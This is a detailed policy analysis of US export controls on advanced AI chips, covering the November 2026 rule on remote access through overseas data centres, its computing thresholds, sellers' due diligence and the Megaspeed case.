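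Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because much of the work is inference. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Suppose the model writes ten answers of equal length and the developer trains it on only the best one. By the formula, for each token of answer length, writing all ten answers takes 20N operations and training on one takes 6N, so about 77 percent of the computation is inference. The process still fits BIS's definition because it evaluates the model's outputs to improve them.

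The developer could divide the work between countries. Rented servers in Osaka might generate and score the answers, while the developer's own chips in Beijing adjust the parameters. The Osaka servers would then be doing work very similar to answering customers' questions, so it is doubtful that the Japanese provider would be using them to "conduct training", as the first activity requires. An American provider would have more difficulty arguing that its service isn't covered, because the third activity includes services that "may assist" training.

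A developer might also rent servers to run a finished model that generates training data for another model. For instance, the first model could produce a million solved chemistry problems, which the developer could use to train the second on Chinese chips. The rented servers never adjust any parameters, so their use is not training under the footnote, though an American provider might again be assisting the second model's training.

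BIS had anticipated this method in the Diffusion Rule. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's parameters were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well. This prevented a company from getting under the threshold by leaving those operations out. BIS included nothing similar in the policy statement.

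In the last case, a Shenzhen company openly releases a general-purpose model that it trained on servers in Osaka. A year later, the Intelligence Bureau downloads the model and uses it to sort reports. The servers were used to train a model for a Chinese company, but the later download does not make the manufacturer's shipment of them a violation if the manufacturer had no reason to expect the bureau to use the model.

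Knowledge also covers what will very probably happen later. Anyone can download a good open model, so a supplier might well expect some military-intelligence unit in China to try it. If that expectation were enough, training almost any successful open model for a Chinese company would require a licence, but few if any would need one if BIS had to show that a particular agency planned to use the model. The policy statement doesn't specify which standard applies. Whether a licence is required could also change between orders. If such a unit publicly adopts the first version of a model, a manufacturer shipping more servers for the second version has much better reason to expect the same use.

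### Whether the purpose should matter

The main argument for a purpose test is that harmless work would not need a licence. A Chinese hospital could rent chips in Osaka to train a model that reads scans, and a shop could train a chatbot. BIS itself wrote in the Diffusion Rule that AI could improve health care, education and climate modelling, and cited a law that calls for controls tailored to serious national security threats. Officials would also have fewer applications to read and could spend more time on customers with military ties.

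A purpose test works best for specialised models. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help non-experts make weapons. A provider could ask what such training data is for, and the question would have a definite answer. That answer might be innocent, since pharmaceutical companies use similar data.

The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how it will be used. The same model can help a shop write advertisements and help an intelligence officer translate documents, and the developer doesn't have to choose between these uses during training. The chip manufacturer may know even less, because it may ship servers months before the provider finds a customer, and longer before anyone uses the finished model. Even an honest statement of purpose at the time of sale could therefore be of little use to BIS.

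The test also gives companies a reason not to learn too much about their customers. A provider that questions its customers closely may discover a military contract and lose the business, while a competitor that asks less keeps renting out its servers. BIS can enforce the ban on deliberately avoiding the facts only if it can show that the competitor suspected something.

BIS's concern about military-civil fusion in China makes the purpose test harder to apply. If officials take that policy to mean that the army will probably obtain any good Chinese model, nearly every Chinese developer fails, and the test becomes a ban on training for Chinese companies. If officials require evidence about each model, they will miss military uses that nobody planned or disclosed at the time of training.

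The alternatives avoid questions about intentions but restrict more civilian work. A threshold based on computation, like the one in the Diffusion Rule, treats a large medical model the same as a large military one and does not cover small models fine-tuned for weapons research. In November 2026 BIS chose a test based on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing power. Below the computing threshold, a supplier may still need a licence depending on the purpose. For example, a single server is far below the November threshold, but a manufacturer still needs a licence to ship one if it knows the server is for China's Intelligence Bureau.

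## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on a case in Jakarta, where the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's successors to the H100 generation. Its customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that planned to train models for finance and drug research. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using much of a data centre in Osaka with about 15,000 Blackwell chips. The Japanese company Datasection ran the site, and Tencent rented through an intermediary. Neither Chinese company could have bought these chips without a licence, but the rentals appeared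 to be legal.

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access through overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (cited in Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

BIS released a rule against the practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. That was unusual, and the Commerce Department seems to have been reluctant. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites Axios reports that Commerce had delayed for a year, although President Trump had approved a rule three times, and that Howard Lutnick worried about trade tensions with China. The delay ended days after Jensen Huang left Nvidia, amid accusations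 that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

### Who needs a licence under section 744.24

The new clause is section 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese customers computing power with a total TPP of more than 12,000,000. "Chinese" here means any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.

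The clause depends on where the customer is headquartered, and the data centre can be in any foreign country. A site in Norway is covered if its customer is headquartered in Shenzhen. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

BIS included the words "direct or indirect access" in the clause, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a broker that passes the capacity on, as in the Osaka arrangement. The clause appears not to cover chips installed in the United States, because it applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. An American provider that rents out servers in Virginia does none of these, though the restrictions on helping military intelligence still apply to it.

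According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips under 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), computers under 4A090, certain servers with encryption, and related software and technology. It does not cover the H20, which falls under 3A991. The supercomputer clause covers H20s for a large cluster in Shenzhen, but section 744.24 does not cover H20s that a Malaysian company buys to rent to the same customer.

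Sellers of foreign-made servers also cannot rely on the EAR's common exemption for products with a small share of American parts if they know of the forbidden use.

### The threshold in chips

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 758 of them total 11,994,592, and a 759th would exceed the threshold. Inquisitr cites a similar estimate of about 750 from TechCrunch. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers, as the table shows. The figures use Nvidia's published speeds for dense calculations, which don't skip zeros.

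| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips that stay within 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 in an eight-chip server | 36,000 | 333 |
| B200 in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 |

A GB200 rack holds 72 chips, so five racks exceed the threshold. The 32 racks in Jakarta have a total TPP of about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold. If the Osaka chips are B200s in ordinary servers, their total TPP is about 540 million, or 45 times the threshold.

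A customer can still do a lot with 758 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s. If an H100 does the same amount of work in an hour, the training time is

2,790,000 chip-hours ÷ 758 chips ÷ 24 hours ≈ 153 days

DeepSeek needed less than two months with 2,048 chips. The H100's faster links between chips might shorten the 153 days a little. But DeepSeek counted only the official training run, and a company starting from nothing would need extra months for the experiments that lead up to it.

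V3 also dates from December 2024. At 40 percent of full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year, so they would take more than a decade to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's figure of 10^26. Training a model on that scale at one site would therefore be very slow under the 12,000,000 limit, but the limit leaves enough computing power to fine-tune models, train smaller ones and run finished ones.

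BIS limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, not how much it uses in total. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year, or 6.1 million chip-hours, and train V3 twice without its provider needing a licence under this clause. Read literally, the clause does cover a company that rents 1,000 H100s for a single day, because that exceeds the threshold, even though the rental comes to only 24,000 chip-hours, less than 1 percent of what V3 took.

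### Adding up customers and sites

Suppose an operator in Osaka rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have about 12.7 million. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Among law firms, Morrison Foerster refers to companies, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to an entity. Because the wording varies, a cautious operator would add the two customers' access together.

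Operators also have to add up the TPP of linked data centres. BIS treats sites as linked if a network lets them run as one system, pooling their equipment, spreading work between them and keeping copies of the same data. A digital link is enough. For example, if a cloud provider gives one Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Bangkok, each site provides 7.9 million TPP. Neither site reaches the threshold if the provider runs them separately, but if it manages them as one pool, the total is 15.8 million and the clause applies.

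The supercomputer clause, by contrast, uses a definition that excludes computers joined over long distances through the internet. Distance matters much less for inference, where a provider can send each question to whichever site is free, than for a simulation or a large training run, where the chips constantly exchange results. By counting linked sites, BIS made it harder to divide inference among several buildings.

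Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation could make compliance easier, but operators could also use it to keep every site below the limit.

A customer can also divide its orders. It could rent 700 H100s from each of three competing providers, none of which knows about the other rentals. Its total TPP would be 33 million, but no provider would have reason to think it needed a licence. The three sites would not be linked in the ordinary sense, though the customer could connect them with its own software. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, but the customer could easily train three smaller models or use all three sites to answer its users' questions.

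### Changes of use and the 90-day deadline

If an operator buys chips for one purpose and later starts providing a Chinese customer with more than the threshold, whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. This applies to the owner, the operator or anyone else, even if they had no part in the original export. Renting servers to a Chinese developer above the threshold now counts as a change of end user, which BIS had left unclear in May 2025.

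The change can also happen on the customer's side. A Korean start-up might sign a two-year contract to rent 5,000 H100s in Osaka, then be bought by a company in Hangzhou. Its ultimate parent would now be in China, although the servers, the contract and the work would be the same. The provider would need a licence to keep serving it, but might not know that unless it learned of the sale.

Operators that were already providing this much computing power when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is unusual, since BIS threatens to restrict later supplies instead of announcing a penalty for the service itself. It may have chosen that wording because export law usually regulates shipments, and an existing service involves no new shipment. The threat is serious for a growing cloud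 provider but weaker for one that plans to use its current chips until they wear out, though it will still need replacement parts.

No such grace period applies to services that begin after publication. Goods already in transit had a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so renting still has a better chance of approval than buying. When a Chinese company wants to buy advanced chips for its own data centre abroad, BIS presumes denial. Case-by-case review also lets officials ask what the customer will do with the chips. The seller can tell that it needs a licence without knowing how the chips will be used, but their use may determine whether it gets one.

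### Headquarters and capacity instead of purpose

The May 2025 policy statement covered a supplier only if it knew that a model was for weapons or military intelligence. Section 744.24 drops that condition. The table compares the two tests, assuming the policy statement applies to rented servers at all.

| Customer and work | Licence under the May 2025 purpose test? | Licence under section 744.24? |
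|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai start-up trains drug-research models on 2,300 Blackwell chips | No | Yes |
| A Beijing company trains a model for Chinese military intelligence on 500 H100s | Yes | No |
| A Korean company trains a model for Chinese military intelligence on 5,000 H100s | Probably | No |
| A Hangzhou shop runs a customer-service chatbot on 1,000 H100s | No | Yes |

The older military-intelligence restrictions remain in force, so a supplier that knew the facts in the second and third rows would still need a licence. But the supplier would have to know the purpose, which is hard to establish. The new clause does not help find a small military project or one run through a company from a country outside the D:5 group.

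In exchange, BIS gets a test based on two facts that exist when the parties sign a contract: how many chips the operator offers and where the customer is headquartered. Neither depends on how the customer later uses the chips.

The drawback is that the clause treats much harmless work as a risk. INF Tech's drug research would need a licence on the same terms as a model for planning cyberattacks. BIS justifies this on the grounds that the same computing power can train or run models that help with weapons, espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. That is a reasonable argument about large clusters, but it applies equally to customers from countries that the clause leaves out. The clause uses the location of a company's headquarters as a rough proxy for the likelihood that a government will obtain the model. A company that its Chinese founder has moved entirely to Singapore may fall outside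 the clause if it has no Chinese parent company, but the clause covers a Hong Kong subsidiary that serves only European hospitals.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Whether a licence is needed still depends partly on use. BIS does not require one for "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies. These systems predict which videos, products or advertisements a person is most likely to choose, then rank them. BIS reasoned that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

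The exemption matters to a company like ByteDance, which recommends videos to TikTok's users around the world and also develops language models. If ByteDance rents 5,000 H100s in Johor for recommendations, the provider needs no licence under the clause. If its engineers then move 2,000 of those chips to training a language model, the 2,000 chips provide about 32 million TPP for a use that is not exempt. The provider then needs a licence, even though the building, the customer and the total number of chips are the same.

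Recommender systems and language models both learn by adjusting parameters on the same hardware, and some newer recommender systems have much the same internal design as language models. The provider would have to rely on the customer's word or on technical evidence, and it is difficult to tell workloads apart without seeing the programs. The exemption also gives customers a reason to describe their work as recommendation.

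The rule is also hard to apply to mixed uses. A Chinese retailer might rent 1,000 H100s and use 600 to recommend products and 400 to run a shopping chatbot. If the 600 exempt chips do not count towards the total, the chatbot's chips come to about 6.3 million TPP and need no licence. If they do count, the total is 15.8 million. A shopping assistant that both chats with customers and suggests products would be even harder to classify.

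Recommender systems are not obviously harmless either. In the same rule, BIS names "weaponized disinformation" as one danger of advanced AI, and a social media company's recommender system determines which posts reach millions of people. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok's American business, partly because members feared that China could influence what TikTok's algorithm showed. BIS may have meant only that a recommender system cannot help to design a missile, but it applied its judgment to a whole class of software without considering who would run it.

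### The dispute over earlier rentals

The rule also contains statements about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese customers before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". Companies care about them because BIS can pursue old violations, and a licence for future service would not excuse a past illegal shipment.

BIS describes section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls", pointing out that exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Crowell & Moring notes that BIS first placed that requirement in section 744.23. Much could depend on how officials interpret "for". If an Indonesian company bought chips to fill an order from a Shanghai start-up, an official could argue that the exporter had sent them to Indonesia for a Chinese entity, even though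 the Indonesian company owned them.

Wiley takes the opposite view. The firm concludes from BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing that US controls did not bar data centres from serving customers in restricted countries. The new rule gives this view some support, since BIS would hardly have needed a new section, with a 90-day period for existing services, if the old one had already prohibited those services.

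In May 2026, BIS (2026) wrote that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of its new guidance. But it limited this assurance to operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR, and whether they are consistent is the point in dispute. BIS also reminded companies how to disclose violations voluntarily.

The strength of each case probably depends on how the operator came to buy the chips. A provider that built a data centre for the general market and rented part of it to Tencent can rely on the cloud opinions. A provider that ordered specific racks because a Chinese customer had agreed to take all of them is more exposed, since the opinions covered only the service and not the earlier shipment of hardware. The arrangements in Jakarta and Osaka seem closer to the second type, though both became public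 a year before the rule and BIS announced no penalty against either operator in that time.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document. The withdrawal removes several licence exceptions, though BIS kept one for manufacturers of advanced computing products. According to Morrison Foerster, companies had been unsure which parts of the old rule still applied, because some parts repeated earlier BIS guidance.

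The Diffusion Rule would have dealt with rented chips differently. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that data centres in most countries would have needed advance vetting, or a licence within a limit on computing power, to import large numbers of chips. The vetting would have pushed operators to separate themselves from China and let US officials see more of their business. These conditions would have applied whether or not an operator had a Chinese customer, whereas Section 744.24 applies only to operators that do. Under Section 744.24, a Norwegian provider whose customers are all European only has to know that they are.

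BIS stayed closer to its old approach for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the new licence requirement applies whoever the data centre's customers are. If Indosat ordered another 32 racks, officials would see a licence application before the racks shipped and could ask about the tenant. Japan is not one of the five countries, so officials would depend on section 744.24 and on what the exporter knew for the data centre in Osaka.

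US-headquartered companies do not need the country licence as long as the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The companies must still comply with section 744.24. For example, an American cloud company can bring 10,000 H100s into Johor without a country licence, but it needs a licence under section 744.24 if it knows that it will rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing for training.

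### Whether the rule slows Chinese developers

Supporters argue that it makes little sense to stop a chip at the Chinese border if a Chinese company can use the same chip in Malaysia. BIS said the rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. Remote access still differs from a shipment because a rented chip stays in a country where US officials may be able to inspect it, the customer cannot take it apart or resell it, and the provider can end the service at any time.

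But the customer can send the finished model home. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each and can be transferred in about nine minutes at 10 gigabits a second. If the main worry is what China can do with a trained model, control over the chips after training does little to address it. That control matters more for inference, because a company that runs its models on rented chips depends on the provider every day.

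Some of the best evidence for the rule's supporters comes from Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. According to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, the start-up Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Another developer, Z.AI, was behind schedule with its next flagship model.

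The rule may not have caused Z.AI's delay. Reuters reported the delay within about ten days of the rule taking effect, when existing services still had most of their 90 days left, although providers may have refused new business early. Moonshot was describing what might happen if it lost access altogether, which a licence could prevent.

Opponents reply that the rule will help Chinese chipmakers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and two of Reuters' sources said the company was considering moving to Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar shifts. Lau expects all Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips in the long run.

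Chinese companies may not be able to buy enough domestic chips. Reuters' sources said Chinese factories could not keep up with demand. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had suspended some of their orders. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. The rule therefore probably reduces the computing power available to Chinese developers in the short term. It will take years to find out whether it also speeds up the growth of the Chinese chip industry, and Beijing was already pressing companies to buy domestic chips before November.

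### Data-centre operators and the comment period

Foreign operators stand to lose customers they had served openly. Some were already under pressure from Nvidia. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a reported demand that cloud providers earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, and quotes the complaint that "It will definitely hurt business". The new clause sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, which a large provider could far exceed while earning only a tenth of its revenue from China. A small provider could stay below it even if all its revenue came from China.

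Operators also complain about uncertainty. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call in Malaysia for more guidance and support with the licence requirements. BIS can answer that the new test is easier to apply than the test in its 2025 policy statement, because an operator no longer has to guess whether a chatbot might reach a spy agency. That holds for a single customer at a single site, but less so for shared sites, linked sites and customers that use some of their chips for recommendations.

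Another complaint is that the rule is unfair to companies that signed long contracts and borrowed money while BIS's published opinions put cloud services outside the EAR. They now have three months to obtain permission or stop. BIS's May 2025 warning to the industry about Chinese customers concerned military and weapons uses. An operator that followed that advice, checked its customers' purposes carefully and found nothing wrong may still lose the contracts.

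BIS relied on a 2018 export-control law to issue the rule without first inviting comments, which it is now accepting until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies focus their comments on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites. BIS will have 29 days after comments close to change either one before the deadline for existing services. In the meantime, operators have to apply or end their contracts under the current text.

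### Malaysia, Singapore and China

Of the countries that have responded, Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply. He also wanted the United States to explain the licence requirements and the rules on serving third parties, as The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially told it what the rule required, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

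By 1 December Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The clause, however, is attached to the chips, so it applies to American, Malaysian and Chinese operators alike. Malaysia can decline to enforce US law on its territory, but it cannot license the chips itself, and an operator that ignored the clause could lose its supply of chips.

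BIS also threatened governments, saying that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. Anwar's objection is partly about sovereignty, and these threats are unlikely to soften it, but they give him a reason not to refuse openly. On 6 December he told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the effects, saying that tens of thousands of jobs could be at stake, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

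Singapore was more conciliatory. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that the country does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The government was discussing the details with US officials. The statement is a better response to the charge of smuggling than to the new clause, because a Singapore company that openly rented chips to a Chinese customer may have broken no law.

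China called the rule "economic coercion", objecting that the United States is dictating whom a company in a third country may serve with chips the company has already paid for. The United States answers that the EAR has long applied to American technology after its sale, and that buyers accept this when they order the chips. However, buyers who ordered before November 2026 did so when BIS's published opinion was that renting out computing power was not an export.

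## What a chip seller can find out about its buyer

Section 744.24 applies only if a seller knows that a data centre will serve Chinese customers on a large scale, so its reach depends heavily on what the seller can learn before shipping. BIS had published advice on this on 13 May 2025, together with its statement on model training. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven red flags and seven checks. BIS wants sellers to run the checks on new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of mostly US-allied countries.

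### The diversion guidance

Many red flags concern the buyer's identity. The buyer might have almost no online presence, share an address with a company on a US blacklist, or give a law firm's office as its place of business. It might want a large order delivered to a home. Others concern the goods' destination. The buyer might name a freight forwarder as the final recipient, or the seller might be unable to find out where the chips will be installed or where a parent company is headquartered. A seller should also be wary if a data centre can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space, or if a cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

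Two red flags about a buyer's history cover far more companies. The first applies to customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when BIS first restricted them, and the second to customers that did and have bought many more since. Demand for AI chips has grown so fast that few large buyers fit neither.

A seller can start by checking when the buyer was incorporated, who owns it and what business it is in. The seller should tell the buyer that US export rules apply, then get a signed certificate that names the end user and describes the intended use. BIS also recommends getting a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. It suggests that the seller visit the site or have a certified auditor confirm the statement. BIS advises looking more closely at data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of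 AI servers, because they could give Chinese companies access to large numbers of chips for training.

Reed Smith told clients that companies dealing in these chips "must conduct heightened due diligence". BIS only encouraged sellers to consider whether its suggestions would improve their existing procedures. Skipping a check doesn't in itself break a rule, but if the seller's chips later go to a forbidden use, investigators can cite the missing check as a sign that the seller preferred not to know.

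The ban on self-blinding still applies, so the Texas manufacturer cannot ignore a report from an engineer who saw a Chinese company's name on the racks. But under BIS's older "Know Your Customer" guidance, which the 2025 document supplements, a seller with no red flags has no general duty to verify what a customer tells it. The red flags therefore largely determine how many questions the seller has to ask.

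### An order for 1,024 chips

Suppose the Texas manufacturer receives an order from a cloud company near Manila that was founded in 2025. The company wants 128 servers with eight H100s each, or 1,024 chips, for a total TPP of about 16.2 million. A reseller in Singapore will handle the payment. The servers will go straight to Manila, into rented space in a data centre with 20 megawatts of power. AI chips don't automatically need a licence for the Philippines, so no official will review the sale unless the manufacturer finds a reason to apply for one.

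| Check | What the manufacturer learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Business licence | The company exists and dates from 2025 | Who was behind the decision to set it up |
| Ownership records | The registered shareholders, and perhaps a Chinese parent | Whether they hold the shares for someone else, or a future tenant is financing the order |
| Search of US blacklists | Neither the company nor its address is listed | Tenants that have not signed yet |
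| End-user certificate | The company promises not to supply chips for weapons or military intelligence | Whether it will keep the promise, and whether it will know enough about its tenants to do so |
| Data centre's statement | The company may operate there, and the site can run 128 servers | Who will log in to them |
| Visit after installation | The servers are in Manila on that day | Whose programs they are running, and where they will be next month |
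| Provider's statement about its users | Whether it admits to having Chinese customers | Customers that rent through a broker, and the work they do |

A seller can detect one kind of fraud by checking the site's power supply. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 128 of them can draw about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. If the site had only 200 kilowatts available, most of the servers would have to be going somewhere else. Sufficient power is much weaker evidence that the order is genuine, because a smuggler could give the address of a suitable data centre and then send the servers on to China.

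The Manila site is above the 10-megawatt mark, so the manufacturer should look at it more closely. That mark is high compared with the threshold of 12 million TPP that BIS set in November 2026. Just 95 H100 servers exceed the threshold, and they draw less than 1 megawatt. Ten megawatts could run about 7,800 H100s in such servers, roughly ten times the number at which the new clause can apply. A seller that looked closely only at sites above 10 megawatts would miss many places where a licence might be necessary.

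BIS's suggested statement for cloud providers is also out of date. In it, a provider declares that it is not giving anyone access to advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of parties headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The Manila company could sign this truthfully while planning to rent all 1,024 chips to a Beijing company that only runs finished models. Since November 2026, the manufacturer has needed a licence if it knows of such a plan, unless the models are commercial recommender systems.

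The manufacturer would do better to ask how many chips Chinese customers will be able to use at once. If the total for all of them together is at most 758, the order stays below the threshold of section 744.24. The manufacturer could then sell without a licence even if it knew that nearly three-quarters of the chips would serve Chinese customers, provided it knew of no military or weapons use.

An honest answer can also become wrong if the cloud company signs its first large Chinese tenant after delivery. The manufacturer may not learn about the tenant until the company asks for a repair or places another order.

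### From the chip maker to the tenant

Nvidia is even further from the tenant than the Texas manufacturer is. Server makers install Nvidia's chips and then sell the servers to data-centre operators, directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). Each company normally has a contract only with its own supplier and customer.

Nvidia can ask a server maker who its customers are and stop supplying it if the answers are unsatisfactory. Nvidia has no right to enter the Manila data centre unless a separate agreement, such as one for a partner programme, grants it. Fortune cites a report that Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell, two American server makers, to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had the servers they had bought. Nvidia presumably went through these companies because they had made the sales.

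A Texas manufacturer that sells chips to a Manila company through a Singapore reseller can ask the reseller for the company's name and address, as BIS recommends when a customer plans to resell. It can also require a certificate signed by the Manila company. If that company later refuses a visit, the manufacturer can complain to the reseller or withhold further supplies, but it cannot demand an inspection unless the contracts provided for one. The reseller has a direct contract with the Manila company but little reason to keep asking questions after the final payment.

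A buyer who lies about the end user can deceive every seller further up the supply chain. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about the end users in deals worth about $390 million, according to Fortune (2025). Customers who use Singapore as a billing location generate about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so a Singapore billing address does not help a seller tell a suspicious order from an ordinary one.

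The owner of the Manila building knows who rents the room and how much electricity they use, but has no contract with the people who log in to the servers. The cloud company has that contract, so it can ask a tenant about its owners and its work, and can cut the tenant off. But a tenant may insist on terms that keep the provider out of its data, and if the tenant is a broker, the provider has no direct right to question the broker's customers. The law firm A&O Shearman observed that BIS's 2025 guidance named foreign cloud providers, while earlier guidance had referred only to American ones.

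BIS suggests that each buyer promise to follow the EAR and "flow down" the same requirements to its own customers. These promises don't automatically give the original seller information about customers further down the chain. For the Texas manufacturer to learn the tenants' names, the reseller and the cloud company would both have to agree to report them and keep doing so after the sale. At that point, the manufacturer's main leverage is that the buyer may need spare parts or more servers.

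### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese games business. By December 2025, Tom's Hardware was describing it as Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia.

Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer about three years ago. Megaspeed had no reported revenue, and a congressional aide said its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told two House committees in December 2026 that "the diligence process did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

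By the standards of BIS's 2025 guidance, Nvidia should have asked more questions. That guidance came out long after the review, but BIS's older list of red flags already included customers with little or no business background. If Teter's answer accurately describes what Nvidia's process found, the process was weak.

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases vary because they measure different things. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* said that in mid-2024 the company was about to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year. The newspaper later put purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate at $4.8 billion or more, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026).

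Reuters examined 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and found deals worth $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That figure covers more than hardware, because the records also include deposits, loans and about $300 million in cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

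Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement under which Megaspeed supplied computing power. The systems cost about $3.5 million each, so they were probably racks of 72 chips. If so, the 440 systems contained nearly 32,000 chips, and their total TPP was more than 100 times the November 2026 threshold.

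The records don't identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China. This matters because, before November 2026, Megaspeed could probably rent chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company legally, but sending them to China would have required a licence.

### What Nvidia and US officials checked

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed for an end-use check and interviewed its chief executive. The statement does not include their findings. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, also in June.

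Nvidia's teams visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that they found no evidence of diversion. Prokerala's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that some equipment was still in boxes awaiting installation, and that Teter halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. According to The Straits Times' account of Teter's testimony, Megaspeed denied Nvidia access to its Malaysian facilities, and Nvidia did not tell the US government about its decision not to sell to Megaspeed.

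Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). It could have cooperated with US inspectors and still refused Nvidia's staff. Without opening the boxes, Nvidia's staff could count them but could not confirm that they held the chips.

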